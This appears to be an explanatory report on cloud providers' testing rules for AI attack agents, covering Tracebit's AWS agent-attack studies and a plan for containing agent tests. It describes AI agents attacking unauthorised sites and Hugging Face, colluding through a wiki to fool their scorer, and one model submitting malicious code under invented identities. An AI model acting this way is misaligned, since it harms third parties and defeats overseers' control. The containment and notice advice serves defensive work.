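In August, AWS added Security Agent to the AI services for which it defends customers against certain claims, according to ConductAtlas (2026). The protection is limited to claims that a service's output infringes someone else's intellectual property, for example because a suggested code fix copied another company's software. It does not cover outages, such as a courier's booking system going down during a test.

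The shop is responsible for that under the customer agreement, except to the extent that a breach by AWS caused the problem. The shop could argue that a failed guardrail was such a breach. That argument would be weak if the agent caused an unexpected side effect, since AWS warns of those. It would be stronger if the agent reached an address on neither of the shop's lists, because AWS states plainly that the network will block such requests. The shop would need the test's settings and a complete log to show that this happened.

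## Tracebit's 951 agent attacks on AWS: speed, volume and notice

Unit 42 did not say how often Zealot succeeded. The security company Tracebit collected far more data by running 951 attacks on a live AWS environment with ten AI models. It published the results in June 2026. Tracebit sells canaries, which are decoys, such as fake passwords, that legitimate users have no reason to touch. The owner gets an alert when someone touches one.

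Tracebit had a commercial interest in the results. In its announcement, it called attacking agents "an existential threat to a company like Tracebit", since an agent that recognised every decoy would make the product useless. By mid-July, it was selling new features based on the research. Its figures on how well canaries work therefore need independent confirmation. Its figures on how agents behave are more useful here, though evidence that attackers are fast also helps Tracebit sell its product.

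### Fourteen minutes to administrator

Each agent started with low-privilege access and tried to become an administrator of the account. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, reports that this took 14 minutes on average. That average can only include runs in which the agent succeeded, and many did not. When agents had no warning about decoys, 20 percent of runs ended in full compromise, which Cox (2026), in *Context bombs*, defines as administrator rights plus a persistent foothold (a way to get back in later). Cox attributes the 14 minutes to "the top models", so the figure is best read as the time a capable model takes when it succeeds.

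Of the agents that became administrators, 95.9 percent had touched a canary before their first critical action, typically about eight minutes earlier. A sentence in the prompt telling agents that they might encounter deception cut full compromise from 20 to 3 percent of runs.

Tracebit has since repeated the exercise several times, and in most cases it tested "context bombs". These began as short texts hidden in decoys to make an AI model refuse to continue, and now include other traps, such as fake documents.

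| Published in 2026 | Runs | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 951 | 10 | Average of 14 minutes to administrator |
| July | 152 | 5 | Context bombs cut runs reaching administrator from 57 to 5 percent |
| September | 82 | Qwen3.8-27B and altered versions | Original reached administrator in 20.5 percent of runs, altered versions in 2.3 percent |
| October | 773 | 7 | Nine kinds of trap cut completed objectives per run from 2.48 to 0.23 |
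| November | 119 | 6 | The same traps cut runs reaching an objective from 58 of 60 to 11 of 59 |

The five models differed widely in how often they gained administrator access. In July, Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 93 percent of its runs without context bombs, compared with an average of 57 percent for all five models.

The software around the model also seems to matter. In October, with all nine traps, GPT-6 Astra reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs and GLM-5.3 in 2 of 10, according to Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026). In November, Tracebit ran both models inside a publicly available attack framework, again with all nine traps. Astra failed in all 10 runs and GLM succeeded in 5 of 9. The samples are small, and the environments may have differed. Still, an operator who has watched a model in one framework should not assume it will behave the same way in another.

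### How Tracebit separated the runs

Tracebit runs the attacks in a cyber range, an environment built for agents to attack. It can set up 120 copies at once, each with about 300 resources. The most complex version imitates a pharmaceutical company, with application roles, backups, secrets and several routes to sensitive data. Tracebit deliberately makes it vulnerable and leaves clues for agents to find. A typical company may be harder to break into, so the 14 minutes is not a reliable forecast for a real attack.

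Tracebit found that agents were discovering footholds left by earlier agents, which could make a later agent look more skilled than it was. Every run now starts in a blank copy of the environment. In a real customer account, a criminal could also use these footholds. Anyone repeating a test therefore has to remove every new user, key and scheduled job before the next run, or delete the whole environment.

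Separate copies keep one run from affecting the next, but, as with Zealot, they do not by themselves keep an agent away from other people's systems. *Making attacking agents pay* calls the environment "controlled" but does not say which network blocks or permission limits Tracebit used. It also does not say whether Tracebit told AWS about the runs or whether AWS intervened in any. Tracebit's announcements of the June results do not mention these points either.

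The October results exclude runs that ended in "provider blocks". These blocks probably came from the companies that supply the AI models rather than from AWS, because Tracebit elsewhere uses "provider" in connection with the model. Tracebit may well have had AWS's approval, and there is no sign that AWS objected.

### Penetration test or simulated event

The runs were arguably ordinary penetration tests, which need no notice. Tracebit attacked environments it had built itself. The runs also fit AWS's definition of a security assessment, since a canary is a security control and Tracebit was checking whether it worked.

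But the runs also resemble a red-team exercise. The agents imitated an intruder who starts with one weak login and may take any route to the goal, and Tracebit measured whether the alarms went off in time. The runs look even more like a capture-the-flag contest, in which players try to reach targets in a system built for the purpose. Tracebit had planted the weaknesses itself, and in October it scored the agents on nine objectives. AWS lists both red-team exercises and capture the flag as simulated events, so the customer has to file a request in either case.

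Some of the activity may also have fallen outside the permitted services. The agents looked for ways to gain privileges, which in AWS means working through IAM. Tracebit also places canaries in Secrets Manager and Parameter Store, two AWS services that hold passwords and settings. None of these three services is on AWS's 2022 list or Cobalt's longer one. The activity was probably still allowed if the agents tested only Tracebit's settings and not AWS's own software. Nobody is likely to read the commands from 951 runs to check this, so the operator would need a program to look for malformed requests.

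A simulated event is the best fit, and filing for one is safer for anyone planning something similar because AWS can object before the runs start. A persistent foothold is another reason to file, since it may involve the kind of remote command and control that needs advance approval, according to Cobalt.

### One form for hundreds of runs

An operator can easily supply the dates and phone number that AWS asked for on its form in 2022. The form also asked for account numbers, which are harder to supply if the operator creates a new account for each run, because the numbers don't exist yet when the form is submitted. The operator can avoid this by setting up a fixed pool of accounts beforehand and wiping them between runs.

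Tracebit could have 36,000 resources running at once, in 120 copies of 300 resources each. Because the copies are alike, an operator can list the contents of one and state how many copies there will be.

The operator doesn't know in advance what steps the agents will take, even in a single run, but can describe the starting access, goal and limits once for the whole series. In October, for example, every agent had a low-privilege identity, the same task and two hours.

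An operator would have to cover the whole series with one request, because filing separately for each run would mean far more waiting than testing. With 120 copies and a two-hour limit, all 773 October runs could fit into about 14 hours, not counting setup, but AWS can take days just to confirm receipt. If the operator later adds a new model or framework, it makes sense to send AWS a short update, because Astra and GLM behaved so differently after the framework changed.

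The form should also give the combined traffic, since 120 agents at 10 requests a second each would send 1,200.

### The arithmetic of repetition

If an agent broke one of AWS's rules in one of every 1,000 runs, an operator who ran it once would have a 99.9 percent chance of staying within the rules. Over 951 independent runs, the chance of no breach would be 0.999^951, or about 39 percent, so the chance of at least one breach would be about 61 percent. The 1-in-1,000 rate is illustrative, and the true rate could be much higher or lower.

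If each run has a chance *p* of a breach and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one breach in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The last column below uses *n* = 2,077, the total number of runs in all five of Tracebit's studies.

| Illustrative breach rate | 10 runs | 951 runs | 2,077 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 61% | 87% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 19% |

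To keep the chance of any breach in 951 runs down to 5 percent, the operator would need an agent that breaks a rule no more than about once in 18,500 runs. Establishing that rate through rehearsals is impractical because it would take more than 55,000 runs without a single breach. By a standard statistical rule, *n* clean runs show with 95 percent confidence only that the breach rate is below about 3 divided by *n*. At the $5.55 a run that Tracebit spent on average for Astra without context bombs, the model alone would cost about $300,000. The result might no longer hold after any change to the model.

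Real runs are not fully independent, because they share a prompt and an environment. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the operator has left open a route to someone else's system, and that an agent would use such a route in 1 run out of 100. The average breach rate is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of at least one breach in 951 runs is only about 10 percent, because nine times out of ten no route is open. If a route is open, the operator should expect nine or ten breaches.

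Because the runs share an environment, the operator can also reduce the risk in all of them at once. Closing the open route prevents all of those breaches, whichever model is running. An external limit like this is much more valuable across 951 runs than in a single test, but the operator has to check it carefully, because a mistake in it also affects every run.

AWS may suspend an account over a single breach of its rules, even one that does little damage. If all the agents share that account, the other runs stop too.

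### What AWS can see

AWS can see much of what an agent does through the control plane. AWS has published an annotated log of an intrusion in which someone used a server's stolen credentials. The log shows that someone used the server's role to try to create a user called "adm1n" and that IAM denied the request. It also shows a successful login to AWS's web console and the address it came from.

A test agent that tried the same things would leave much the same log entries, and the log has no field for the owner's consent. In a post about GuardDuty, its threat-detection service, AWS describes analysts who investigate an alert and conclude that their own vulnerability scanner caused it. They can tell because they know which scanner their company runs, which AWS usually doesn't know.

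AWS can interpret attacks on its own decoys more easily. Its MadPot network has tens of thousands of sensors that imitate vulnerable systems and record about two billion interactions a day, according to *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации* (Antipov, 2026). No customer has a reason to attack these sensors, so AWS does not have to wonder whether the owner agreed to an attack. It can use what it learns to block similar traffic elsewhere.

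### The same framework in tests and crimes

ARTEX is an open-source framework in which a person gives a team of AI agents a goal and the agents work out the steps. A developer released it for penetration testing in late July 2026. Criminals were using it by early October, according to TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft*, and the developer stopped publishing the code, but copies were already circulating. Arete's *threat actor leverages ai to breach fortigate devices* counts about 4,100 internet addresses that may be running it.

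AWS says that between 3 October and 5 November, MadPot sensors captured requests from ARTEX agents that contained the agents' working memory from criminal campaigns. This is much better evidence of intent than a control-plane log, because an agent's memory can include its goal and the victims it has already attacked. But AWS got the memory only because the agents sent it to a decoy. An honest operator should not want AWS to learn about a test that way, because the memory could also contain a client's passwords.

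Criminals and researchers have both used AntiFox, a modified copy of ARTEX, to look for the same kinds of things on AWS, so the choice of tool reveals little about whether an attack is authorized. The security company Arctic Wolf found criminals using it with valid AWS credentials to list accounts, permissions, databases and storage in customers' environments. Amazon responded that its services had not been compromised and had "operated as designed". For its November study, Tracebit used AntiFox to attack its own range on AWS, starting with limited permissions. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that agents touched a canary in all 59 runs that included these traps. With five of the six models, the median time to the first touch was under five minutes.

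A ban on AntiFox would therefore stop legitimate research, while criminals would move to another copy. This supports AWS's policy of letting customers choose their own tools.

### Ninety-four actions in 12.7 minutes

On 3 December 2026, AWS described an intruder on another MadPot decoy. The decoy posed as an MCP server, which gives AI models access to outside tools, and offered fake tools for fetching cloud credentials and running commands. According to *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026), the intruder chose the credential tool within 348 milliseconds of reading the tools' descriptions. Within ten seconds it had tested the fake credentials and opened a second connection.

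It then set up scheduled jobs to stay in the system, listed storage buckets and IAM users, and tried five ways of getting data out. It carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. Antipov adds that about a quarter of the actions were less than half a second apart, and that the longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the intruder changed tactics.

AWS concluded "with moderate confidence" that the intruder was an autonomous agent. It reasoned that a person would have needed longer to understand unfamiliar tools and that an ordinary script could not have used them, though it acknowledged that a carefully written script could be as fast. AWS could not be certain what kind of intruder it was watching, even on its own decoy with every action recorded. In a customer's account, it would also have to work out whether the intruder had permission.

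Ninety-four actions in 12.7 minutes averages one every eight seconds, too slow to count as a flood under any reasonable limit on requests. An agent can take over an account while sending less traffic than a busy administrator, so AWS has to look at what the commands do as well as how many there are.

### Whether notice still helps

Automatic detection is faster than reviewing requests, which takes AWS days. Within five minutes, agents had reached an objective in 41 of the 71 October runs without context bombs, so a request review would be too slow to help anyone respond. AWS would also need detection even if every honest customer filed a request, because criminals do not file them.

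But a request can give AWS the owner's consent, the expected accounts and the name of someone to call, which detection can't, even if nobody can predict the agent's steps. If an alert comes from a listed account within the stated dates, AWS has a good reason to phone the operator before suspending anything. AWS does not promise to do this, and its automatic defences may act before any employee looks at the request.

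Giving AWS notice also carries a risk, because AWS might mistake a real break-in with stolen credentials for part of the test. The operator can reduce this risk by naming the roles the agents will start from and the addresses they will use, so that activity from anywhere else still looks suspicious. This works less well once an agent takes over another role, which is often the purpose of the test. The operator therefore needs a log of every role the agents take on, and must be able to check it during a call with AWS.

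The operator can also place canaries just outside the agent's scope and have a program end the run when the agent touches one. In Tracebit's June runs, the median time to the first touch was under two minutes. A canary cannot undo the action that set it off, and an agent may leave its scope without touching one, so canaries work best as a backup to a network block.

AWS does not ask for notice of a single test of the shop's web server, which is a permitted target, and giving it adds little. Notice matters more for a series like Tracebit's, because hundreds of agents will repeatedly imitate attackers, and a mistake that is rare in one run becomes likely across all of them. Waiting a week for AWS to review one request is a minor delay compared with losing the account halfway through the series.

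## Agents that probed outside systems without a test being authorised

Between May and July 2026, some AI agents attacked systems whose owners had never agreed to a test, whereas Tracebit's agents attacked an environment that Tracebit had built for them. OpenAI's agents tried to break into public data sites while looking up statistics, and later broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. During a UK government evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. No person chose these targets, although the providers' testing rules assume that a person does.

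### Looking up statistics

Some benchmarks include research questions that require a lot of searching. One question is which of four US states had the most school counsellors for each student reported as a victim of racial harassment in 2017–2018, and the answer is in a table on a government website. Agents given tasks like this sometimes resorted to attacks when they couldn't get the data in the ordinary way.

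Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) described three cases of AI agents probing outside systems without an authorised test in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, written for Transluce, a non-profit that investigates AI systems. They used the public records of urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses, which the agents had used to get round limits on their internet access. The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agents made only a few attempts on each and apparently failed, though the records are incomplete. The researchers linked the Data USA and Australian attempts, but not the New Mexico one, to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed was its own.

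A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* that agents had sent the US Department of Education more than 200,000 requests on 17 June, including a crude attack that failed. The department's website holds the answer to the question about counsellors. The department said it had seen no effect on its services.

Australia's prime minister said on 23 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to break into four government websites and succeeded with one, where they wrote files to an internal server of the national health system, according to Сизов (2026), in *Протягом місяців агенти OpenAI атакували онлайн-бази даних, щоб знайти маловідомі факти*.

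The agents' job in these cases was to find and read public data. OpenAI had not ordered a test and the owners had not consented to one, so the agents had no permission to test. An agent went beyond its scope no later than its first attack, whether or not the attack worked. Sending 200,000 requests for public data may not be a break-in, but it could overload a smaller site. Smalley (2026) reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* that Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, counted 55 sites from which the agents had taken data, most of it public.

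It is unclear when OpenAI found out. Sizov points out that Transluce found the evidence in only weeks, using public records. OpenAI presumably had its agents' logs and could have found it sooner. OpenAI says it has since notified dozens of affected organisations.

### An evaluation with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what the most capable AI models can do, including whether criminals could use them for cyberattacks. In July 2026 it ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The agents had to break into the networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models, the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, but did not tell them what else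 they were allowed to do with it. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people, organisations or services outside the simulation. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it apparently mistook an unrelated open-source project on GitHub for part of the task. It submitted malicious code to the project, invented people to vouch for the code and emailed the maintainers under false names. A maintainer rejected the code. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), a suspicious member of the public tested the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. AISI found no real-world harm.

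Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about 21 percent. This rate is far higher than the 1 in 1,000 used earlier to illustrate the risk of repeated runs. It does not predict the rate in ordinary tests, partly because a mistake in some of AISI's prompts led agents to believe the task could not be solved within its scope. But agents also left the scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

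AISI did not know at the time. The evaluation began on 25 July, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's evaluation was supposed to be much more tightly confined. Its agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a known vulnerability in a target program. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the agents were meant to run in an isolated sandbox and use the internet only to install certain software packages.

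OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models. OpenAI gave METR's investigators more than a thousand transcripts. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them found a way to exchange messages through the system that supplied software packages, and about 1,200 agents eventually joined in. They worked together on ways to fool the program that scored them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scoring worked.

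The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Hugging Face said in a report quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the only customer data they accessed was five datasets of benchmark solutions. The agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

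The break-in at Hugging Face was clearly outside the agents' scope, but they had already crossed a boundary when they began to communicate. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool flagged agents that were using an improvised message board to move around OpenAI's network. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI therefore knew that its agents were not staying where it had put them, though this does not mean it knew about the attack. It has since acknowledged that early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

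### Which clouds were involved

| Incident | Where the agents ran | Where the targets ran |
|---|---|---|
| Data sites | Unconfirmed, though related activity came from Azure addresses | Unconfirmed |
| Software project | AISI's research environment, cloud provider unconfirmed | GitHub |
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's systems, cloud provider unconfirmed, and a sandbox on Modal | Hugging Face's servers, cloud provider unconfirmed |

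OpenAI's agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. Researchers traced 98.5 percent of the suspected agent edits there to Azure addresses, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. The attempts on the data sites plausibly came from Azure too, but this evidence does not prove it. The requests to the data sites passed through urlquery.net, so a site owner who checked the logs would probably have found the scanning service's address and complained to the wrong company.

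OpenAI's agents ran code in a sandbox that a customer of Modal, which rents out computing power, had left open to anyone on the internet. They used the sandbox to reach the internet more easily. METR says the agents did not compromise Modal's own infrastructure.

### Where permission to test ends

The providers' testing permissions cover only systems that the customer owns or has permission to attack, so none of them would have covered these acts. AISI could authorise an attack on its simulated networks, whichever cloud they ran on, but not on a stranger's software project. OpenAI had no test to authorise in the case of the data sites, so only ordinary contract terms and the law applied.

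Those terms include the provider's acceptable use policy, which covers attacks launched from its cloud whether or not the customer calls them a test. Microsoft's policy prohibits even failed attempts, so the agents that probed Data USA broke it if they were running on Azure. The target website's terms may also apply. GitHub confirmed that some actions in AISI's evaluation broke its terms of service. Microsoft owns GitHub but excludes it from its testing rules, so following those rules would not have authorised the actions.

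Microsoft's clause on secrets fits what happened at Hugging Face particularly well. An agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the other agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* refers to other third parties whose publicly exposed credentials the agents used in the attack. On Azure, this would be like the earlier example of the bakery's storage key, but with hundreds of agents using the key.

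### Intent, effects or the account

The agents' intentions could hardly excuse any of this under the providers' terms. Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira told Fortune (2026) that the agent in the Hugging Face attack "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it sent a destructive command to the cloud, it used a setting that only simulates the result, but it was still inside someone else's systems without permission.

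Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulations and found that the model's reasons for this belief were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Providers therefore shouldn't give much weight to an agent's statement that it thought its target was fake.

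The operator's intentions matter a little more, because AWS and Microsoft offer some protection for good-faith research. But OpenAI's agents attacked the data sites while looking up statistics, not while doing security research, so OpenAI would find it hard to claim that protection, even though it meant no harm.

Google's testing rule depends on a test's effects, but it only permits tests of the customer's own projects, so a failed attack on somebody else's website is not an authorised test even if it did no damage. Effects matter more when a third party claims for its losses, and AWS's customer agreement can pass those losses on to the customer.

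AWS holds customers responsible even for activity they did not authorise, so who holds the account matters most. This rule is simple to apply because the provider knows who holds the account, even if it knows nothing about the agent.

The Modal customer's case shows the weakness of this approach. Under terms like AWS's, the customer would have been responsible to the provider for OpenAI's agents. Leaving the sandbox open was careless, but the customer did not start the agents and could not stop them. The provider may have to shut down the sandbox to end the attack, but it would be unfair to hold the customer solely responsible.

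### Responsibility for an act nobody ordered

There is a strong argument for holding OpenAI and AISI responsible, even though OpenAI did not order an attack on Hugging Face and AISI did not order one on the GitHub project. The argument is that they had control and the project's maintainers did not. An operator chooses the model, decides how much of the internet it can reach, arranges the monitoring and can stop the run.

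Excusing operators for acts they didn't foresee would also reward them for not looking for such acts. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained access to a third party's real systems in January, during an evaluation that was supposed to have no internet connection (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). Anthropic found the case because it was searching old transcripts, and a company that never searched could truthfully say it knew of no such incident.

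An operator may also be able to foresee the kind of act but not its details. Nobody at AISI could have named the GitHub project beforehand, but OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack by 23 July, two days before AISI began its evaluation with open internet access and the filters off. Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising". AISI admits that it should have reconsidered the risk of internet access sooner as models improved, and now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected (AISI, 2026).

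An operator can take reasonable precautions and still fail to contain its agents. OpenAI restricted its agents' internet access, but they got past the restriction through a previously unknown vulnerability. Operators also often use models they did not train. AISI had no say in how Anthropic trained Mythos 5, and only a model's maker can correct a tendency to attack people the model can identify as real.

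This objection is stronger for small customers. Suppose the shop from the earlier examples buys an agent to compare courier prices, and the agent tries to break into a courier's database. The shop asked for a price list, didn't switch off any safeguards and had no reason to expect an attack. It may not have an employee who could recognise an attack in the log.

Heavy penalties might also make operators less open. AISI published its own failures, and OpenAI invited outside investigators. The METR investigators acknowledged that their report might discourage other companies from doing the same.

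These are good reasons not to punish the shop, but weaker reasons to excuse it from paying. The cloud provider has to stop the attack whoever is to blame, so it can reasonably suspend the shop's access before discussing fault. The shop started the agent and the courier did nothing, so the shop should pay for the courier's losses first, then recover the money from the model's maker if the model was at fault. That would be harsh if the shop's contract with the maker rules out such claims.

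OpenAI and AISI have less of an excuse than the shop. OpenAI made and ran the models, and had an alert two weeks before the attack. AISI deliberately opened the internet connection and switched off the filters.

The argument that nobody could have foreseen such an act is also getting weaker. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the newer model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, again with its filters off. An operator who now runs a cyber test with a model like this and an open internet connection can hardly claim that an attack on an outsider was unforeseeable.

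## A worked plan for one agent run on all three clouds

Suppose the online shop wants to test the same small application on all three clouds. It builds one copy in a dedicated AWS account, one in an Azure subscription and one in a Google Cloud project. Each copy has a web server, a server role that can switch to a backup role, and a database of invented orders, one of them marked. The agent starts with a junior employee's login, which can do little more than list the servers, and must read the marked order. It runs 40 workers in parallel, on one cloud at a time.

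The agent runs on a machine in the shop's office, and all its traffic leaves through a gateway, a second machine that the agent can't log in to. The gateway holds the list of permitted destinations and the rate cap. It also runs a program, the launcher, that starts and stops the test. Because the gateway is outside the three clouds, the agent can't change it by taking over a cloud role.

### Consent and notice

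The shop owns all three copies, so its director can consent to the test. If a security firm runs the agent, Microsoft requires that consent in writing, and a letter is useful on the other clouds too. The letter should list the account, subscription and project numbers, the dates, the starting login, the gateway's address and the person who can stop the test. The launcher looks up which account the login belongs to and doesn't start the test if the letter doesn't list that account. If the shop bought the agent, IANS recommends that the shop also document the seller's responsibilities.

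Azure and Google need no notice. On AWS, a weak login and a marked record make the test look like a capture-the-flag exercise, so the shop should file a simulated event request. AWS sets a deadline of 14 business days for stress tests but none for other events, so allowing three weeks is a sensible precaution. Under the March 2022 policy, an authorised customer could test until the end of the period in its request, so the shop should ask for enough time to repeat a failed run. The shop can set the launcher to start only within those dates and the starting login to expire on the last one.

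Cobalt reports that AWS bans targeting S3 buckets, so the shop puts the marked order in a database. It does the same on Azure and Google Cloud so that it can compare the results.

### Three isolated accounts

Separate accounts meet all three providers' scope limits, provided nothing connects the accounts to the shop's real systems. One dummy system replaces the courier's booking system and another replaces the payment company.

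The AWS account should belong to an organisation, a group of centrally managed accounts, but it must not be the organisation's management account, because AWS's central permission limits do not apply there. On Azure, the shop can put the subscription in a separate trial tenant to keep the application's users and roles separate from the company's real ones. The Google project should sit under an organisation so that the shop can set restrictions from above.

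On Azure, the web server should be an ordinary virtual machine rather than an Azure Function. The agent then has no shared container to break out of, so the shop avoids the rule that testing must stop after a break-out.

### Limits on permissions

The shop needs limits that apply to every role in the account, since the agent is supposed to take some of them over.

AWS offers service control policies for this. They cap what users and roles in an account can do, including the account's root user and roles with full administrator permissions, according to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*. The shop's policy should deny requests to create servers or functions, stop the web server, delete the database or switch off logging. This helps the shop comply with AWS's ban on denial of service, including the kind that takes only one command. The policy should also deny any action on resources outside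 the shop's organisation, and AWS publishes an example of this rule that customers can copy.

These policies do not restrict the management account, the special roles that let AWS services act for a customer, or users and roles from outside the organisation. If the bakery's key from the earlier example were for an AWS account and the agent found it, the shop's policy would not restrict what the key could do. Before the run, somebody should sign in to the test account as an administrator and try each forbidden action.

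Azure has no exact equivalent. According to Microsoft, Azure Policy checks the state of resources, no matter who changes them, while a separate system of roles controls what each user may do. Azure Policy can therefore block the creation of a new server, and one of its settings can block certain actions on existing resources. But it doesn't stop someone from reading an order, because reading doesn't change a resource. So the shop has to check that no role grants access outside the test subscription.

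The shop should set the policy one level above the subscription, on a management group that contains it, and give the application's roles no rights at that level. The Owner role carries full rights over policies within its scope, so an agent that became Owner of the subscription could remove a policy set there.

On Google Cloud, organisation policies can restrict how a project's resources are set up, for example by blocking public IP addresses on servers. VPC Service Controls puts a perimeter around Google-managed services, such as BigQuery and Cloud Storage, and can block requests that would copy data across it. If Zealot's bucket was in a project outside the test environment, such a perimeter could have blocked the export. The perimeter does not filter ordinary web traffic, so the project also needs a firewall.

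### Where traffic may go

The gateway lets the agent reach only the application, the provider's control plane and the service that runs the model. Cloud providers reassign addresses between customers, so AWS advised testers in 2019 to verify who owned each address before a test. The gateway should repeat that check during the run, since an address that belonged to the shop at the start may be reassigned before the run ends.

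An agent that takes over the web server can send traffic from there that bypasses the gateway, so each cloud account needs its own block on outbound traffic.

AWS's Network Firewall can limit traffic to a list of permitted domains, but it normally relies on the name the sender gives, so an agent could name a permitted site while connecting to a different address. According to AWS's *Stateful domain list rule groups in Amazon Network Firewall*, which covers AWS's China regions (other regions may differ), customers can also require the address to match the name. If they check only the address, the list does not block anything by default, so they have to check both. The firewall inspects only traffic from its own network unless the customer adds others, and the name check covers only web traffic, so the shop also needs a general block on everything else.

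Azure customers often filter traffic with network security groups, but a team with Owner permissions can rewrite them. Microsoft's *Enforce consistent policy with Azure Virtual Network Manager* describes an example company where several teams open remote desktop access to the internet against company policy. An agent with an Owner role could open an outbound route in the same way. Central security admin rules prevent this because Azure evaluates them before network security groups, as Microsoft's *Security admin rules in Azure Virtual Network Manager* explains. The shop can use these rules to block all outbound traffic the application does not need. The application needs no storage account, so the shop can block all traffic to Azure storage, which also keeps the agent from reaching other customers' storage accounts.

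On Google Cloud, a firewall policy set above the project does the same job.

### Working out the rate cap

Forty workers that each send 30 requests a second send 1,200 a second in total, or 4.32 million an hour. If the shop's website handles 200 requests a second on its busiest day, the agent would send six times that. This load would be hard to spot from bandwidth alone, because at 2 kilobytes a request the traffic comes to about 19 megabits a second, less than 2 percent of the 1 gigabit a second that AWS once advised as a maximum.

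A shared cap at the gateway is more reliable than a limit on each worker because the agent may start more workers, and the cap applies to all of them together.

| Set-up | Requests a second | Requests an hour | Time to send 4.32 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 workers, 30 requests a second each | 1,200 | 4.32 million | 1 hour |
| 60 workers, 30 requests a second each | 1,800 | 6.48 million | 40 minutes |
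| Any number of workers, shared cap of 50 a second | 50 | 180,000 | 24 hours |

A cap of 50 requests a second gives each of the 40 workers an average of 1.25. The gateway has to enforce the cap every second rather than every hour, because the equivalent hourly limit of 180,000 would let the agent send 1,200 requests a second for two and a half minutes, which could be long enough to take down a small server.

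The shop also needs lower caps within the 50, perhaps five control-plane commands a second and ten login attempts a minute. It should flood-test all the caps before the run, as described for AWS. Tested caps help the shop comply with AWS's clause on tools, AWS's ban on request floods and Microsoft's ban on excessive traffic. They also make the agent less likely to disturb Google's other customers.

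AWS allows up to 50,000 requests a second in simulated DDoS attacks, but only when approved partners run them. Other testers may not flood anything, so the limit gives them no allowance, even for 1,200 requests a second, which is only 2.4 percent of it. AWS has not said that either rate is too low to count as a flood.

### Other people's secrets

Microsoft prohibits testers from retrieving other people's secrets as well as using them, and the shop needs different controls for each.

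To keep the agent from using credentials from outside the test accounts, a program on the gateway can sign in for it, as suggested for Azure, after checking who owns the credential. AWS has a command that returns the account number for an access key without using the key, and a Google service account's key file identifies its project. The program signs in only if the credential belongs to one of the three test accounts. If it belongs to somebody else or the owner is unknown, the program pauses the run.

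The agent could also try the key from the web server it has taken over. On AWS, the shop can send the server's control-plane traffic through a private connection called a VPC endpoint and attach a policy to the endpoint. An example policy from AWS allows a request only if both the caller and the resource belong to the customer's organisation, so it would refuse requests made with the bakery's key. The policy applies only to requests that pass through the endpoint, so the firewall has to block the public route.

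Preventing retrieval is harder. The gateway helps by blocking public code repositories, and the shop can search the application for other people's keys before the run. But the search can miss a key in an unusual format, or one that an outside developer left in a software package. The tool that passes files to the agent can hide anything that looks like an unknown key, but it relies on the same kind of pattern matching, so some risk remains.

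### When to stop

The launcher can end or pause the run without asking the model. It should do so when:

- the agent reads the marked order
- the time allowed for the test runs out
- the connection drops without explanation
- the agent finds a credential with an unknown owner
- a command succeeds although the shop's permissions should have blocked it
- the database returns an order that the shop did not invent
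- a provider sends a message about abuse.

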